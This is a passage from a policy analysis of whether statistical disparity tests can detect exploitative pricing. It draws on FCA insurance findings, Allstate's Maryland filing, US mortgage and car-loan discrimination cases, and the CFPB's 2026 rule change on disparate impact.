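The FCA also surveyed customers and matched their answers to their policies. It could calculate margins for 2,371 home customers and 5,108 motor customers. It classed people as possibly unaware if at least two of their answers suggested they didn't understand how insurers set prices. In home insurance, margins on these customers were 6 percentage points higher than on everyone else. In motor insurance, the difference was only 1 point.

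Some home customers said they could get a better deal but that the savings weren't worth the hassle. The median margin on these customers was 14 points higher than on those who thought they already had one of the lowest prices. It is harder to call someone exploited if she knowingly pays £20 more to avoid an evening of form-filling.

The FCA found no link between insurers' margins on customers and its estimates of how much those customers would pay to avoid the effort of switching, though it admitted this effort is hard to measure. It found much stronger evidence that insurers earned more from people who didn't realise their price was uncompetitive.

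Firms also made it easier for customers to stay without making an active choice. All firms in the sample offered automatic renewal when a customer first bought a policy, and most enrolled customers unless they opted out. Customers usually had to phone to cancel automatic renewal, even if they had bought the policy online. Firms' margins on home insurance customers were 11 points higher for those on automatic renewal than for those who weren't, after controlling for tenure and other factors. A few firms used whether a customer was on automatic renewal to predict how much they would be willing to pay.

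If insurers had been personalising prices to make cover affordable, they should have earned lower margins on people with low incomes. The FCA found no evidence of this. For combined home insurance, insurers earned higher margins on people with incomes below £30,000 than on those with higher incomes. The test covered only people who already had insurance, so it excluded anyone whom high prices had driven out of the market.

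Older people were more common among those paying high prices, mainly because they had stayed with their insurers for longer. Motor customers aged 65 or over had been with their insurer for more than four years on average, compared with less than two years for those under 45. After controlling for this difference in tenure, the FCA found no consistent evidence that older people paid more. A disparity test that controls for tenure would therefore miss the main reason older people paid more.

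### One in three, compared with whom?

According to the FCA, 1 in 3 of the surveyed customers who paid high prices showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. To tell whether insurers charged vulnerable people more, we also need to know how common these characteristics were among all customers.

London Economics' *General Insurance Pricing Practices* (2019), the report on the survey, gives the figures needed to check. Among all the home customers who answered the relevant questions:

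- 25.1% had been through a major life event, such as a divorce
- 13.4% had an illness or disability that affected their daily activities
- 3.0% could not cover their living costs for more than a week without their main source of income
- 1.6% had little confidence in managing money.

These add up to 43.1%, but 6.3% of customers had at least two of the characteristics and so are counted more than once. If they all had exactly two, 36.8% of customers (43.1% − 6.3%) had at least one. If some had three or four, the share could be as low as about 32%. So roughly 1 in 3 of all the home customers surveyed were vulnerable by this definition, much the same as among those who paid high prices.

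The comparison is approximate, because some people declined to answer some questions. The survey also had a larger share of older people than the market as a whole. London Economics could not compare its figures with a national rate, because the FCA's national survey used more questions to identify vulnerability. But the FCA's technical annex also concludes that vulnerable customers were not over-represented among those with high margins.

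The FCA did find that insurers earned higher margins on vulnerable customers on average. In home insurance, the average margin was 35% for people with at least one characteristic of vulnerability and 44% for those with low financial resilience, compared with 31% for everyone surveyed. Average margins could be higher for vulnerable customers even if they were no more likely to pay the highest prices, for example because they received fewer of the deepest discounts.

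These averages don't control for other differences between customers, and the figure for people with low resilience comes from a small group. When the FCA did control for such differences, it had to use postcodes as a rough guide to vulnerability. In its main analysis, margins on home insurance were about 3 points higher for customers in poorer areas, but the difference nearly disappeared when it controlled for the size of expected claims.

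### From 6 points to 0.7

The home insurance figures also show how a price difference can shrink when an analyst groups customers by the wrong characteristic. Unaware customers had margins 6 points higher than other customers. Among people with two or more characteristics of vulnerability, 68% were unaware, compared with an average of 57%. If awareness were the only reason that vulnerable people paid more, their average margin would be higher by

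$$(0.68 - 0.57) \times 6 = 0.66 \text{ percentage points}$$

or about 0.7 points. Most of the 6-point difference disappears because most people in both groups are unaware, and many vulnerable people are not.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what vulnerable people paid. It assumes that being unaware adds the same amount to everyone's margin and leaves out every other reason for a higher price. The 4-point difference between customers with at least one characteristic and everyone surveyed suggests there were other reasons. Elsewhere in its report, the FCA gives a slightly lower average of 55% for unawareness, which would make the answer about 0.8 points.

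Suppose that every customer's expected claims cost £150, and that the margin is 35% of the price for aware customers and 41% for unaware ones. Aware customers pay £231 and unaware customers £254, a difference of £23. The difference between group averages is much smaller. A group in which 57% are unaware pays £244 on average, and a group in which 68% are unaware pays about £2.60 more, or 1%.

In this example, even a group whose members were all unaware would pay only 4% more than a group with average awareness, which is below Colorado's 5% threshold. The insurer could charge every unaware customer an extra £23 and still pass. If race or sex predicts awareness less well than vulnerability does, a test based on it would find an even smaller gap.

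### Do insurers have to recover their discounts?

Insurers told the FCA that they raised prices at renewal mainly to recover the discounts they gave to new customers. They sometimes sold a first-year policy for less than it cost. An insurer that did this and never raised the price would lose money on every such customer, so some increase at renewal is not in itself evidence of exploitation.

The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report Annex 1* (2020) also reports that many industry respondents said discounts for new customers encourage competition and give many people low prices. Some firms said that predicting a customer's value over several years helps them provide complex or niche products. The FCA accepted that adjusting prices to customers' behaviour can benefit competition.

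Insurers' profits also partly support the defence. Home insurers received an average premium of £231 per policy and made about £8 from the insurance itself, or £25 including add-ons, investments and other income. The FCA found no evidence that profits were excessive overall. Insurers seem to have spent much of the money they made from loyal customers on attracting new ones and giving them discounts.

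But the discounts depend on the later price rises as much as the rises depend on the discounts. Suppose that a new customer's chance of buying a policy is 0.4 − 0.01*m*. If the insurer expects no profit from her in later years, its best margin is £20. If it expects £60 of later profit, it maximises

$$(0.4 - 0.01m)(m + 60)$$

and the best margin is −£10. The insurer sells the first year's cover at a loss because it expects to charge her more later.

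An insurer's need to recover a discount also justifies only limited extra profit. Suppose an insurer charges a new customer £50 less than cost, then raises her price by £20 a year relative to cost until she pays £50 more than cost. The insurer's losses and gains cancel out over the first six years. If she stays for four more years at the same margin, she pays £200 more in total than it cost to serve her. Someone who switches every year gets the £50 discount each time and never repays it. The FCA found that many firms kept raising margins after recovering the initial discount.

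In its 2019 analysis, the FCA found little evidence that unaware customers paid lower margins in their first year than similar customers who were more aware. If discounts simply gave customers their later overpayments in advance, those who would overpay most should have received the largest discounts. In its final report, the FCA said that insurers did compete to find and attract customers who wouldn't switch or negotiate. But they could compete by spending more on marketing, which doesn't reduce what those customers pay.

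The FCA estimated that insurers, intermediaries and comparison websites together spent about £2.4 billion a year competing to attract business. Customers who avoided high prices had to spend time searching and switching, and home insurance customers in the survey valued that time at an average of £38 a year. So the practice could leave customers worse off even where competition had used up most of the profit. The FCA has since banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones.

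### Allstate's plan for Maryland

The FCA published only market-wide results, to protect firms' confidentiality. Customer-level prices from a single insurer are rarely available, but one set comes from the United States, where many states prohibit this kind of pricing. In 2013, Allstate, a large insurer, asked Maryland regulators to approve a new way of pricing car insurance, and it later supplied the proposed prices for 92,792 policyholders. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed these data in 2020 with the consumer group Consumer Reports.

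Allstate had built a new model of its customers' risk. For each policy, the filing listed the customer's current price, the price calculated from the new risk model, and the price Allstate proposed to charge for now. The proposed price depended partly on retention models, whose inputs included how many times the customer had renewed, her current premium and her recent price changes.

The retention models were proprietary, so The Markup worked backwards from the prices. It first fitted a regression of the proposed price on the other two, which revealed an unusual cluster of customers with large increases. It then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. The tree correctly classified 99.69% of the test policies as having a decrease or no change, a small increase, or a large increase. Only about 2%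 of customers faced large increases, so overall accuracy could have been high even if the tree had missed them all, but it identified 356 of the 366 in the test data.

When the risk model indicated a higher price, Allstate usually limited the increase to about 5%. But the limit was usually 20% for customers who were already paying more than $1,883.97 for six months and were due an increase of at least $381.

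For example, two 32-year-old men in the same county were both due an increase of about 22%. The one paying $814 would have paid 4.8% more, or $39, while the one paying $2,617 would have paid 20% more, or $522.

The proposed discounts were much smaller. According to the risk model, more than half of customers were paying too much, but no one would have received a discount of more than 0.5%. The median overpaying customer was paying $150 too much and would have saved $1.92. One man was paying $6,149.75 when his modeled price was $1,795.52, and Allstate planned to take $5.83 off his bill. On average, overpaying customers would have received about $216 less than they were due, which totals roughly $10.5 million every six months across their 48,700 policies.

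Men, people aged 41 to 62 and people in postal areas where at least 75% of residents were not white would have been over-represented among customers facing large increases. Customers aged 63 or over would have been especially likely to be due a discount but not get most of it. The racial comparison used each area's racial make-up because the filing did not record customers' race.

About 98% of all customers would have avoided a large increase, so a disparity test that counted avoiding one as the favourable outcome could have missed the racial pattern in large increases. A test of large increases would also not have covered the discounts that Allstate planned to withhold from over 25 times as many people.

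Allstate declined to answer The Markup's detailed questions and did not dispute any specific part of the statistical analysis. It said its pricing complied with state law and the Maryland proposal was meant to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". It also called the reporting misleading because it concerned a plan the company had never used. Maryland had rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory, so the analysis covers proposed prices rather than prices customers paid. The Markup found that Allstate was using retention models in at least ten other states but could not say whether they had the same effects there.

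Allstate's explanation is reasonable for the caps on increases, since a customer whose price would otherwise jump by 22% benefits from a slower rise. It doesn't explain the limit on discounts, because customers are unlikely to leave an insurer for cutting their price. In a letter to regulators in Georgia, Allstate argued that such plans do not harm customers because its total revenue stays the same. But revenue can stay the same while customers who pay too much for their risk subsidise those who pay too little.

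## When do disparity tests catch exploitation after all?

A disparity test can detect exploitation when it falls much harder on one protected class than on everyone else. Allstate's Maryland plan was partly such a case, because its large increases would have fallen disproportionately on mostly non-white areas. A wide gap can appear when vulnerability is far more common in one class, when a firm aims a harmful product at that class, or when the vulnerability is itself a protected trait, such as a disability. Much of the best evidence comes from American lending.

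### Who accepts an expensive loan?

In many markets, such as first-class air travel, the people willing to pay the most are usually well off. Gillis, in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination* (2025), argues that the opposite is true of credit, because people often accept an expensive loan when they don't know of a cheaper one or can't manage without the money. She therefore expects demand-based pricing of loans to hurt minorities and women, although Bar-Gill and colleagues expect algorithms to reduce discrimination in consumer markets more broadly.

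Her argument rests on shopping, financial literacy and tight budgets. Borrowers who approach several lenders tend to pay less for a mortgage, but many people take the first offer. People who score poorly on financial literacy tests pay higher rates than others with similar loans and credit records. They may also find it harder to shop, because comparing mortgages means weighing interest rates against fees and guessing how long they will keep the loan. Households short of cash may accept a high rate because they have no other way to pay for a car.

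According to research that Gillis cites, minority borrowers have lower financial literacy on average, live in areas with fewer mortgage lenders, and are more often short of cash. She attributes part of this to past discrimination. Where banks long refused to lend, families had less chance to learn about mortgages, and fewer lenders compete for their business today. Her evidence on women is more limited. It includes a study in which loan and borrower characteristics explained only part of the higher mortgage rates that women paid.

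Suppose a lender adds half a percentage point to the rate of anyone it expects not to compare offers. If it expects this of 60% of the protected class and 30% of the comparison group, the average surcharge is 0.30 points in the protected class and 0.15 in the comparison group. The surcharge also raises monthly payments, which makes borrowers more likely to default. Demand-based pricing can therefore create some of the risk that lenders cite to justify high rates.

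### Mortgages that carry no default risk for the lender

It is hard to show that a lender charges for something other than risk, because a risky borrower may also be willing to pay more. Mortgage researchers address this by studying loans where someone else bears the risk of default. Many US lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take on that risk for a known price. Other loans carry federal insurance against default. If two borrowers cost the lender the same under these schemes but one pays a higher rate, default risk doesn't explain the difference. Mortgage lenders must also record applicants' race, so researchers don't have to guess it.

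Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* and found that Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year, while an earlier version (2019) had estimated $765 million. Online lenders had similar disparities to other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller ones on some federally insured loans. This only partly supports the idea that technology reduces discrimination.

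Gillis reports the gap as 2 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On a $250,000 mortgage, 5 basis points cost $125 in the first year. The total is large because the market is large. In slides from 2019, Bartlett and colleagues calculated that each extra basis point costs minority borrowers $160 million a year.

The differences between individual borrowers are much larger. Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo, whose work Gillis describes, compared similar borrowers with similar loans and found a gap of at least 54 basis points between the cheapest tenth and the most expensive tenth, worth about $6,500 on a $250,000 loan. If rates follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 21 basis points. A racial gap of 5 basis points would then be about 0.24 standard deviations, below the cut-off of 0.30 that the Upstart monitor used. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different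 data, but it suggests that a gap costing minority borrowers hundreds of millions of dollars could fall below a test's cut-off. The test would also miss most of the difference between good and bad deals, because most of it lies within each racial group.

Researchers also disagree about whether minority borrowers pay more overall. Bhutta and Hizmo found that minority borrowers paid higher rates on federally insured loans but less in discount points, which are upfront fees for a lower rate, and that the two differences cancelled out. They think minority borrowers tended to choose this combination. Gillis objects that they have no direct evidence of choice, so lenders may have steered borrowers towards it. Willen and Zhang argue that Bhutta and Hizmo's method doesn't properly account for differences in the options lenders offered.

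### The dealer's cut

Car loans have produced larger gaps. When a dealer arranges a loan, the finance company quotes the dealer a "buy rate" based on the borrower's risk. The dealer can often charge the customer a higher rate and keep part of the extra interest. A customer who doesn't know about the buy rate has little reason to object.

In 2013, the CFPB found that Ally Financial's dealers had marked up loans to Black borrowers by 29 basis points more than loans to white borrowers with similar buy rates. The difference was 20 basis points for Hispanic borrowers and 22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. By early 2016, there had also been cases against Fifth Third Bank and the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, with gaps of 27 to 36 basis points for Black borrowers. On a five-year loan of $20,000 at about 6%, a gap of 29 basis points costs the borrower about $160.

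The test worked well here partly because it compared markups instead of whole interest rates. In the example of the insurer with a £3 gap, average premiums differ by only 0.7%, but average overcharges, £33 and £30, differ by 10%. To compare markups, a regulator has to know what the firm would have charged for risk alone. Car lenders already calculated that figure as the buy rate, but it may not be available from a model that produces a single price.

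Some of these cases involved deliberate targeting. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the car dealer Liberty Chevrolet had told sales staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers higher markups, saying that these customers had limited education. Liberty settled the case. If the allegation is true, the dealer used race to find customers it thought it could exploit.

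Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on markups in 2018. Private class actions had already become harder in 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled in an employment case that leaving decisions to local managers was not a uniform policy that employees could challenge together. An algorithm that applies the same pricing rule to every customer looks more like a uniform policy, so this obstacle may matter less as software replaces the dealer's judgement.

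### Loans aimed at Black neighbourhoods

Reverse redlining means lending in minority neighbourhoods on unfair terms, whereas redlining means refusing to lend there at all. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Jean Robert Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortg. Co., Inc. et al* (2025) describes an extreme example. Emigrant, a New York lender, offered a refinancing loan called STAR NINA. NINA stands for "no income, no asset", because applicants didn't have to disclose either. Borrowers needed a credit score below 600 and a home worth about twice the loan. After a missed payment, the interest rate could jump to 18%.

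Felipe Howell, a retired homeowner in Queens, borrowed $200,750 from Emigrant against a house worth $430,000. His initial rate was 10.375%, so interest alone came to about $1,740 a month. When the rate rose to 18%, interest rose to about $3,010. He could not keep up, and Emigrant bought the house for $1,000 at a foreclosure sale 18 months after the loan. Howell received nothing, although he had owned nearly all of the house before he borrowed.

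Emigrant could profit from such defaults because the value of the house covered the debt, the extra interest and the legal fees. The program generated $50 million in interest in 2008. According to the homeowners' lawyers (Geballe, Miller and Ramchandani, 2025, *Brief in Opposition*), delinquency rates reached 50%, compared with 6% for loans to borrowers with poor credit in general.

A disparity test could have caught this, if it had compared the right outcome. In an internal email from 2006, an Emigrant executive listed the share of the bank's loans to each group that were STAR NINA loans. If getting one of its other loans counts as the favourable outcome, the adverse impact ratios are far below the usual thresholds:

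| Year | STAR NINA share, Black borrowers | STAR NINA share, white borrowers | Ratio of other loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50% | 22% | 0.64 |
| 2005 | 75% | 40% | 0.42 |
| 2006 | 70% | 48% | 0.58 |

A test of approval rates would have counted every STAR NINA loan as a success. The difference persisted in an analysis of neighbourhoods with similar credit scores, incomes, education and home ownership. Between 2005 and 2008, the lender, Emigrant, spent 76% of its advertising budget on four newspapers with mainly Black and Hispanic readers.

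Eight Black homeowners sued, and a jury found in 2016 that Emigrant had discriminated. A second jury awarded four of them a total of $722,044 and the other four, whose foreclosures were still under way, $1 each. The Second Circuit upheld the judgment 2–1 in February 2025. The dissenting judge thought the homeowners had sued too late and that the trial judge had not clearly told the jury to compare the effect on different groups. According to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review reverse-redlining lawsuit* (2026), the Supreme Court refused on 12 January 2026 to hear Emigrant's appeal, so the judgment stands. CFPB's *Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortgage Co. & Emigrant Bank* says courts have recognised for decades that targeting harmful products at protected groups breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

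In 2006, nearly half of Emigrant's loans to white borrowers were STAR NINA loans too, but a white borrower who lost a home to one would ordinarily have no discrimination claim. The Second Circuit explained that the homeowners were suing for discrimination and not for the bad loans. The homeowners could not detect discrimination from their own paperwork. One couple began to suspect it only in 2009, when they noticed in the lobby of a foreclosure court that the other people there for Emigrant cases were also people of colour.

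By then Emigrant had already withdrawn the loan, in 2008, after New York's banking regulator criticised its 18% default interest rate that year. The regulator objected to the loan's terms, which were harmful to any borrower.

### When age or disability is the protected trait

A disparity test is most sensitive when it groups people by the trait that makes them vulnerable. If a firm overcharges disabled customers and nobody else, the gap between disabled and other customers equals the whole overcharge. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on disability, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination based on age.

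Insurers usually know their customers' ages, so a comparison by age could reveal price walking. Suppose half of an insurer's motor customers aged 65 or over have stayed for more than five years, compared with a fifth of those under 45. Suppose also that customers who have stayed that long pay £370, the average the FCA found for them, and everyone else pays the new-customer price of £285. The older group then pays about £328 on average and the younger group £302. This gap of about 8% would exceed Colorado's 5% threshold.

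Controlling for tenure would hide this gap, and the tests in Colorado's draft would not have checked for it because they covered only race. Disability is a different problem because firms often don't know which customers are disabled and can infer little about it from names and addresses.

### How many customers does it take to detect £3?

Smaller gaps may still be detectable if a firm has enough customers. In practice, prices vary for many reasons besides overcharging, and this variation can hide a small difference between groups. The number of customers needed in each group is

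$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the gap, *σ* is the standard deviation of prices, and the two *z* values depend on how reliable the test has to be. For a significance level of 5% they are 1.96 and, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, 0.84. With a gap of £3 and a standard deviation of £100,

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 100^2}{3^2} \approx 17{,}400$$

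The insurer in the example has 50,000 customers in each group, which is easily enough to detect the gap. For a small insurer with 2,000 in each group, the test would detect the same gap less than one time in six. Controls for risk can help, provided they don't also remove the overcharge. If they cut the unexplained variation to £50, about 4,400 customers per group are enough.

Large firms can therefore detect very small differences, but differences below a practical-significance threshold don't count against them. With a standard deviation of £100, a gap has to reach £30 to meet the Upstart monitor's cut-off, and about 175 customers per group would be enough to detect a gap that large. With a gap below £30, the insurer would pass even if it had data on a million customers.

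Without thresholds, a large firm would have to investigate trivial differences in almost every product. But thresholds are not law, and Gillis notes that in 2023 the US housing department declined to set a statistical one for disparate impact. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a £3 difference is enough, but the suit would be over that £3, not the £100 that each vulnerable customer lost.

### When the test has to guess race

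For loans other than mortgages, US credit rules limit what lenders may ask about race, so tests of car loans and credit cards usually rely on estimates of borrowers' race. Chien and colleagues list missing information about protected groups among the main practical problems in the 15 algorithmic discrimination cases they studied.

Wrong guesses mix the groups together. Suppose 80% of the people the analyst labels as Black are Black, along with 10% of those she labels as white, and everyone else is white. If wrongly labelled people pay the same on average as others of their race, then

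$$\text{measured gap} = (0.80 - 0.10) \times \text{true gap}$$

A true gap of £3 appears as £2.10. To detect it with the same reliability, the insurer needs about 35,600 customers per group, roughly twice as many, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Extra data can make the smaller gap statistically significant, but the gap will still be underestimated. A true gap of 6% would appear as 4.2% and fall below Colorado's threshold.

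The errors don't always shrink the gap. If the Black customers the analyst mistakes for white live in richer areas and pay lower prices, leaving them out of the Black group raises the group's average price. An analyst who knows how often the method is wrong can partly correct for this, but she also has to know how the errors relate to price.

### Does extra profit count as a business need?

A lender can still defend a large, well-measured gap with a business justification. Gillis finds it unclear whether the extra profit from demand-based pricing counts as such a justification.

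On a narrow reading, only differences in credit risk justify unequal prices. The Bartlett study's abstract presents this as the law. The settlement with Ally supports this reading, since it stated that the markups did not reflect creditworthiness and that no legitimate business need justified them. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts was also hostile to the lender's argument that disparities merely reflected what borrowers were willing to pay.

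On a broad reading, profit counts too. Guidance from several US banking regulators lists "cost and profitability" among the relevant factors. The housing department said in 2023 that profitability might be relevant but refused to make it an automatic defence. Gillis adds that regulators in the markup cases may have suspected dealers of charging customers by race. If so, those cases provide little evidence about a model that ignores race and charges more to anyone unlikely to compare offers.

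The Emigrant verdict doesn't resolve the question either. The judge told jurors to consider whether the loans served a "substantial, legitimate" interest of the bank. But according to Geballe and colleagues, jurors weren't asked on the verdict form whether they had found intentional discrimination, disparate impact or both. They may never have had to decide whether profit was a good enough reason for the loans.

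If courts adopt the broad reading, a disparity test could detect exploitation without giving anyone the power to stop it. The narrow reading is much tougher on lenders, but it would also forbid some harmless practices. For example, a lender that matches competitors' offers charges less to people who shop around, and even a tiny racial gap in who shops around could make the policy unlawful.

Gillis would replace this all-or-nothing choice with a judgement of harm that weighs the size of the disparity against the legitimacy of the pricing strategy. She finds it worse to charge people more because a model predicts they are confused than to give a discount to someone who brings in a rival offer. Algorithms could make this distinction easier to enforce, since investigators can check what a model was trained to predict. But her approach still starts with a disparity, and a lender that exploited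 confused borrowers equally in every class would show little. She wrote before the 2026 change to the federal credit rules.

### The same markup for everyone

When regulators win, the remedy may close the gap without ending the overcharge. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Passport Automotive Group, a car dealer it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. The order allowed Passport either to charge every customer no more than the buy rate or to add the same number of basis points to everyone's loan.

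Unlike the first option, the second keeps the markup and removes only the differences. Suppose a dealer's markups average 1.30 percentage points for Black customers, who take out 20% of its loans, and 1.00 point for white customers, who take out the rest. If the dealer charges everyone 1.06 points instead, the disparity disappears and the dealer's income stays the same, as long as the loans are similar in size and no customers leave. Each customer with a five-year loan of $20,000 then pays roughly $600 in extra interest. Some of that may be fair payment for arranging the loan, but a disparity test can't measure how much.

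A uniform markup still helps many vulnerable customers, including white ones. An average markup of 1.00 point may include people who paid nothing because they negotiated and others who paid 2.5 points because they didn't know they could. The new rule more than halves the second group's markup but raises the first group's.

Regulators have not always insisted on uniform prices. A 2022 order against another dealer group, Napleton, allowed it to depart from its standard markup when a customer presented a better offer from a competitor, provided it kept a record. This preserves a reason to shop around, but customers who don't shop around still pay the standard markup. If Gillis is right that minority borrowers compare fewer offers, some of the racial gap would return.

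## Which laws reach exploitation that is not discrimination?

Ally's settlement over car-loan markups rested on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender with the same racial gap today would face a much weaker federal threat, because a CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Other laws can be applied without comparing protected classes, because they depend on whether customers could have avoided the harm, understood the deal or afforded the loan, or on whether the price matched the risk.

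### Why the CFPB removed the effects test

Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. Under the new wording, the Act does not provide for that test. A lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait to favour or disfavour people with that trait.

The lender that adds a surcharge for borrowers it expects not to compare offers will impose it more often on the protected class, where such borrowers are twice as common. Under the old rule, a borrower in that class could begin a case by showing this disparity. Now she would also have to show that the lender designed or applied the criterion to disadvantage her class. Training a model only to maximise profit is unlikely to produce such evidence.

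CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action as well as its motive. The credit statute forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the Bureau found no similar language about effects. The Bureau also worried that fear of liability could push lenders to consider race in designing their policies, or deter them from using cheaper methods whose effects on each group they can't predict. It mentioned doubts about whether the doctrine is constitutional but didn't rule on them.

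The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the critics' legal case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. In a 1976 report on the Act, a Senate committee told courts to look to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. Regulators then applied disparate impact to credit for nearly 50 years, and Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. The Bureau accepts that the Senate report and an earlier House report are evidence for disparate impact, but gives more weight to the Act's text.

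The practical dispute is about lenders' incentives. Many opponents told the Bureau that lenders' growing use of AI makes the doctrine more important. An industry group replied that lenders already have every reason to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. This is a fair point about people wrongly refused a profitable loan, but the profit motive does not protect someone like Felipe Howell, whose loan from Emigrant was profitable because he was likely to lose his house.

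### What remains of the disparity route

Disparate impact still applies to mortgages and other loans secured on a home, because the Supreme Court upheld it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but the repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. The Act generally doesn't cover car loans, credit cards or payday loans. Those borrowers can try to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the credit statute, or they can use state law.

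According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, and California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong ones. Not all of them provide for disparate impact. In September, 14 state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The same month, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

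Borrowers can also still bring reverse redlining claims under the credit statute if they can prove intent. Advertising like Emigrant's, in newspapers with mainly Black and Hispanic readers, could support such a claim. The Federal Reserve, rather than the CFPB, writes the credit discrimination rules for most car dealers.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, represented by lawyers including Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the loser will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League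 and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought the other case on 29 October.

Even if the challengers win, they will only restore a test that a lender can pass while exploiting every group equally. The CFPB's rule doesn't affect claims like those against Credit Acceptance, which don't depend on a racial gap.

### Could the customer have avoided the harm?

Two federal statutes forbid unfair practices, the Federal Trade Commission Act for most businesses and the Dodd-Frank Act for consumer finance. Under both, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

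Ben, who paid four £100 fees on a £300 payday loan and then defaulted, has clearly suffered a substantial injury. Whether he could reasonably have avoided it depends on how much he needed to know beforehand. The CFPB has given opposite answers. In 2017 it adopted a rule declaring it both unfair and abusive to make payday loans without checking that borrowers could repay them. It reasoned that many borrowers couldn't predict how long they would stay in debt. In 2020, under new leadership, it revoked that part of the rule. It now said that borrowers didn't need to predict their own time in debt as long as they understood that many people struggle to repay such loans.

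In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, only inexperienced borrowers underestimated their repeat borrowing, a finding that does not fully fit either position. Those borrowers have a good claim under the 2017 reading, but under the 2020 reading a general awareness that people get stuck in payday debt could defeat it.

The benefits are also hard to weigh. Asha used the same kind of loan to repair her car and keep her job. If the practice is payday lending as a whole, her gain counts against Ben's loss. But if the practice is lending without checking whether the borrower can repay, only the gains that such a check would prevent should count.

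Regulators and courts accept that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the test could cover overcharges too small for any one customer to sue over. Inertia is a harder case, because an insurance customer who knows she could save £20 by switching but stays anyway could easily have avoided the loss. The argument is stronger for a customer who doesn't know that insurers raise prices at renewal.

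### Two doctrines applied to the same models

Regulators have also used unfairness law against discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission first did so in its case against Passport, the car dealer accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. The CFPB announced a similar policy in 2022, but a federal court struck it down in 2023, and the Bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

Gillis and colleagues tested how this use of unfairness would differ from disparate impact. Their models used three public datasets: US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, German credit records to predict whether a borrower was a good credit risk, and mortgage applications from Boston to predict whether a lender approved the mortgage. The protected trait was sex in the German data and race in the other two.

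For each dataset, they trained five common types of model with different settings and inputs, including versions designed to reduce disparities. They kept the more accurate ones, between 250 and 464 per dataset. They then chose one as the lender's existing model and determined which of the others could replace it under each doctrine.

For disparate impact, they assumed that an alternative qualifies if it loses no more than a fixed amount of accuracy, *t*:

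$$A_0 - A \le t$$

Here *A*₀ is the accuracy of the existing model and *A* that of the alternative. They tried values of *t* up to 2 percentage points. For unfairness, they allowed the lender to lose more accuracy if the gap between groups shrank enough in return:

$$A_0 - A \le c\,(G_0 - G)$$

where *G*₀ and *G* are the two models' gaps in favourable predictions. They set *c* between 0.25 and 1. At 0.25, each point of lost accuracy has to buy a reduction of at least four points in the gap. At 1, a reduction of one point is enough.

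The doctrines often gave different results. In the census data, one model narrowed the gap by 0.75 points and lost less than a point of accuracy. It qualified under a lenient version of disparate impact but under no version of unfairness, because the gain was too small for the accuracy lost. In the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap but were 4.5 points less accurate. Those models could qualify under unfairness but not under disparate impact. In the mortgage data, one alternative was both fairer and more accurate than the existing model. Gillis and colleagues had deliberately started from a model that could be improved on both counts, because a lender that searches only for accuracy is unlikely to happen upon the fairest of its accurate models.

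These results depend on one reading of each doctrine, and neither regulators nor courts have settled which reading is right. Nobody has fixed how large a gap counts as substantial injury. If disparate impact applies from a gap of 10 points and unfairness only from 15, the existing German model can be challenged only for disparate impact. But Gillis and colleagues note that unfairness could instead have the lower threshold, because a gap too small to matter for disparate impact might still reflect a serious injury to a few people. The law also doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender should give up for each point of reduced disparity, or whether that rate should stay constant. The simulation counted only accuracy as a benefit, because a lender could defeat almost any claim if it could count all the efficiency gains from using AI.

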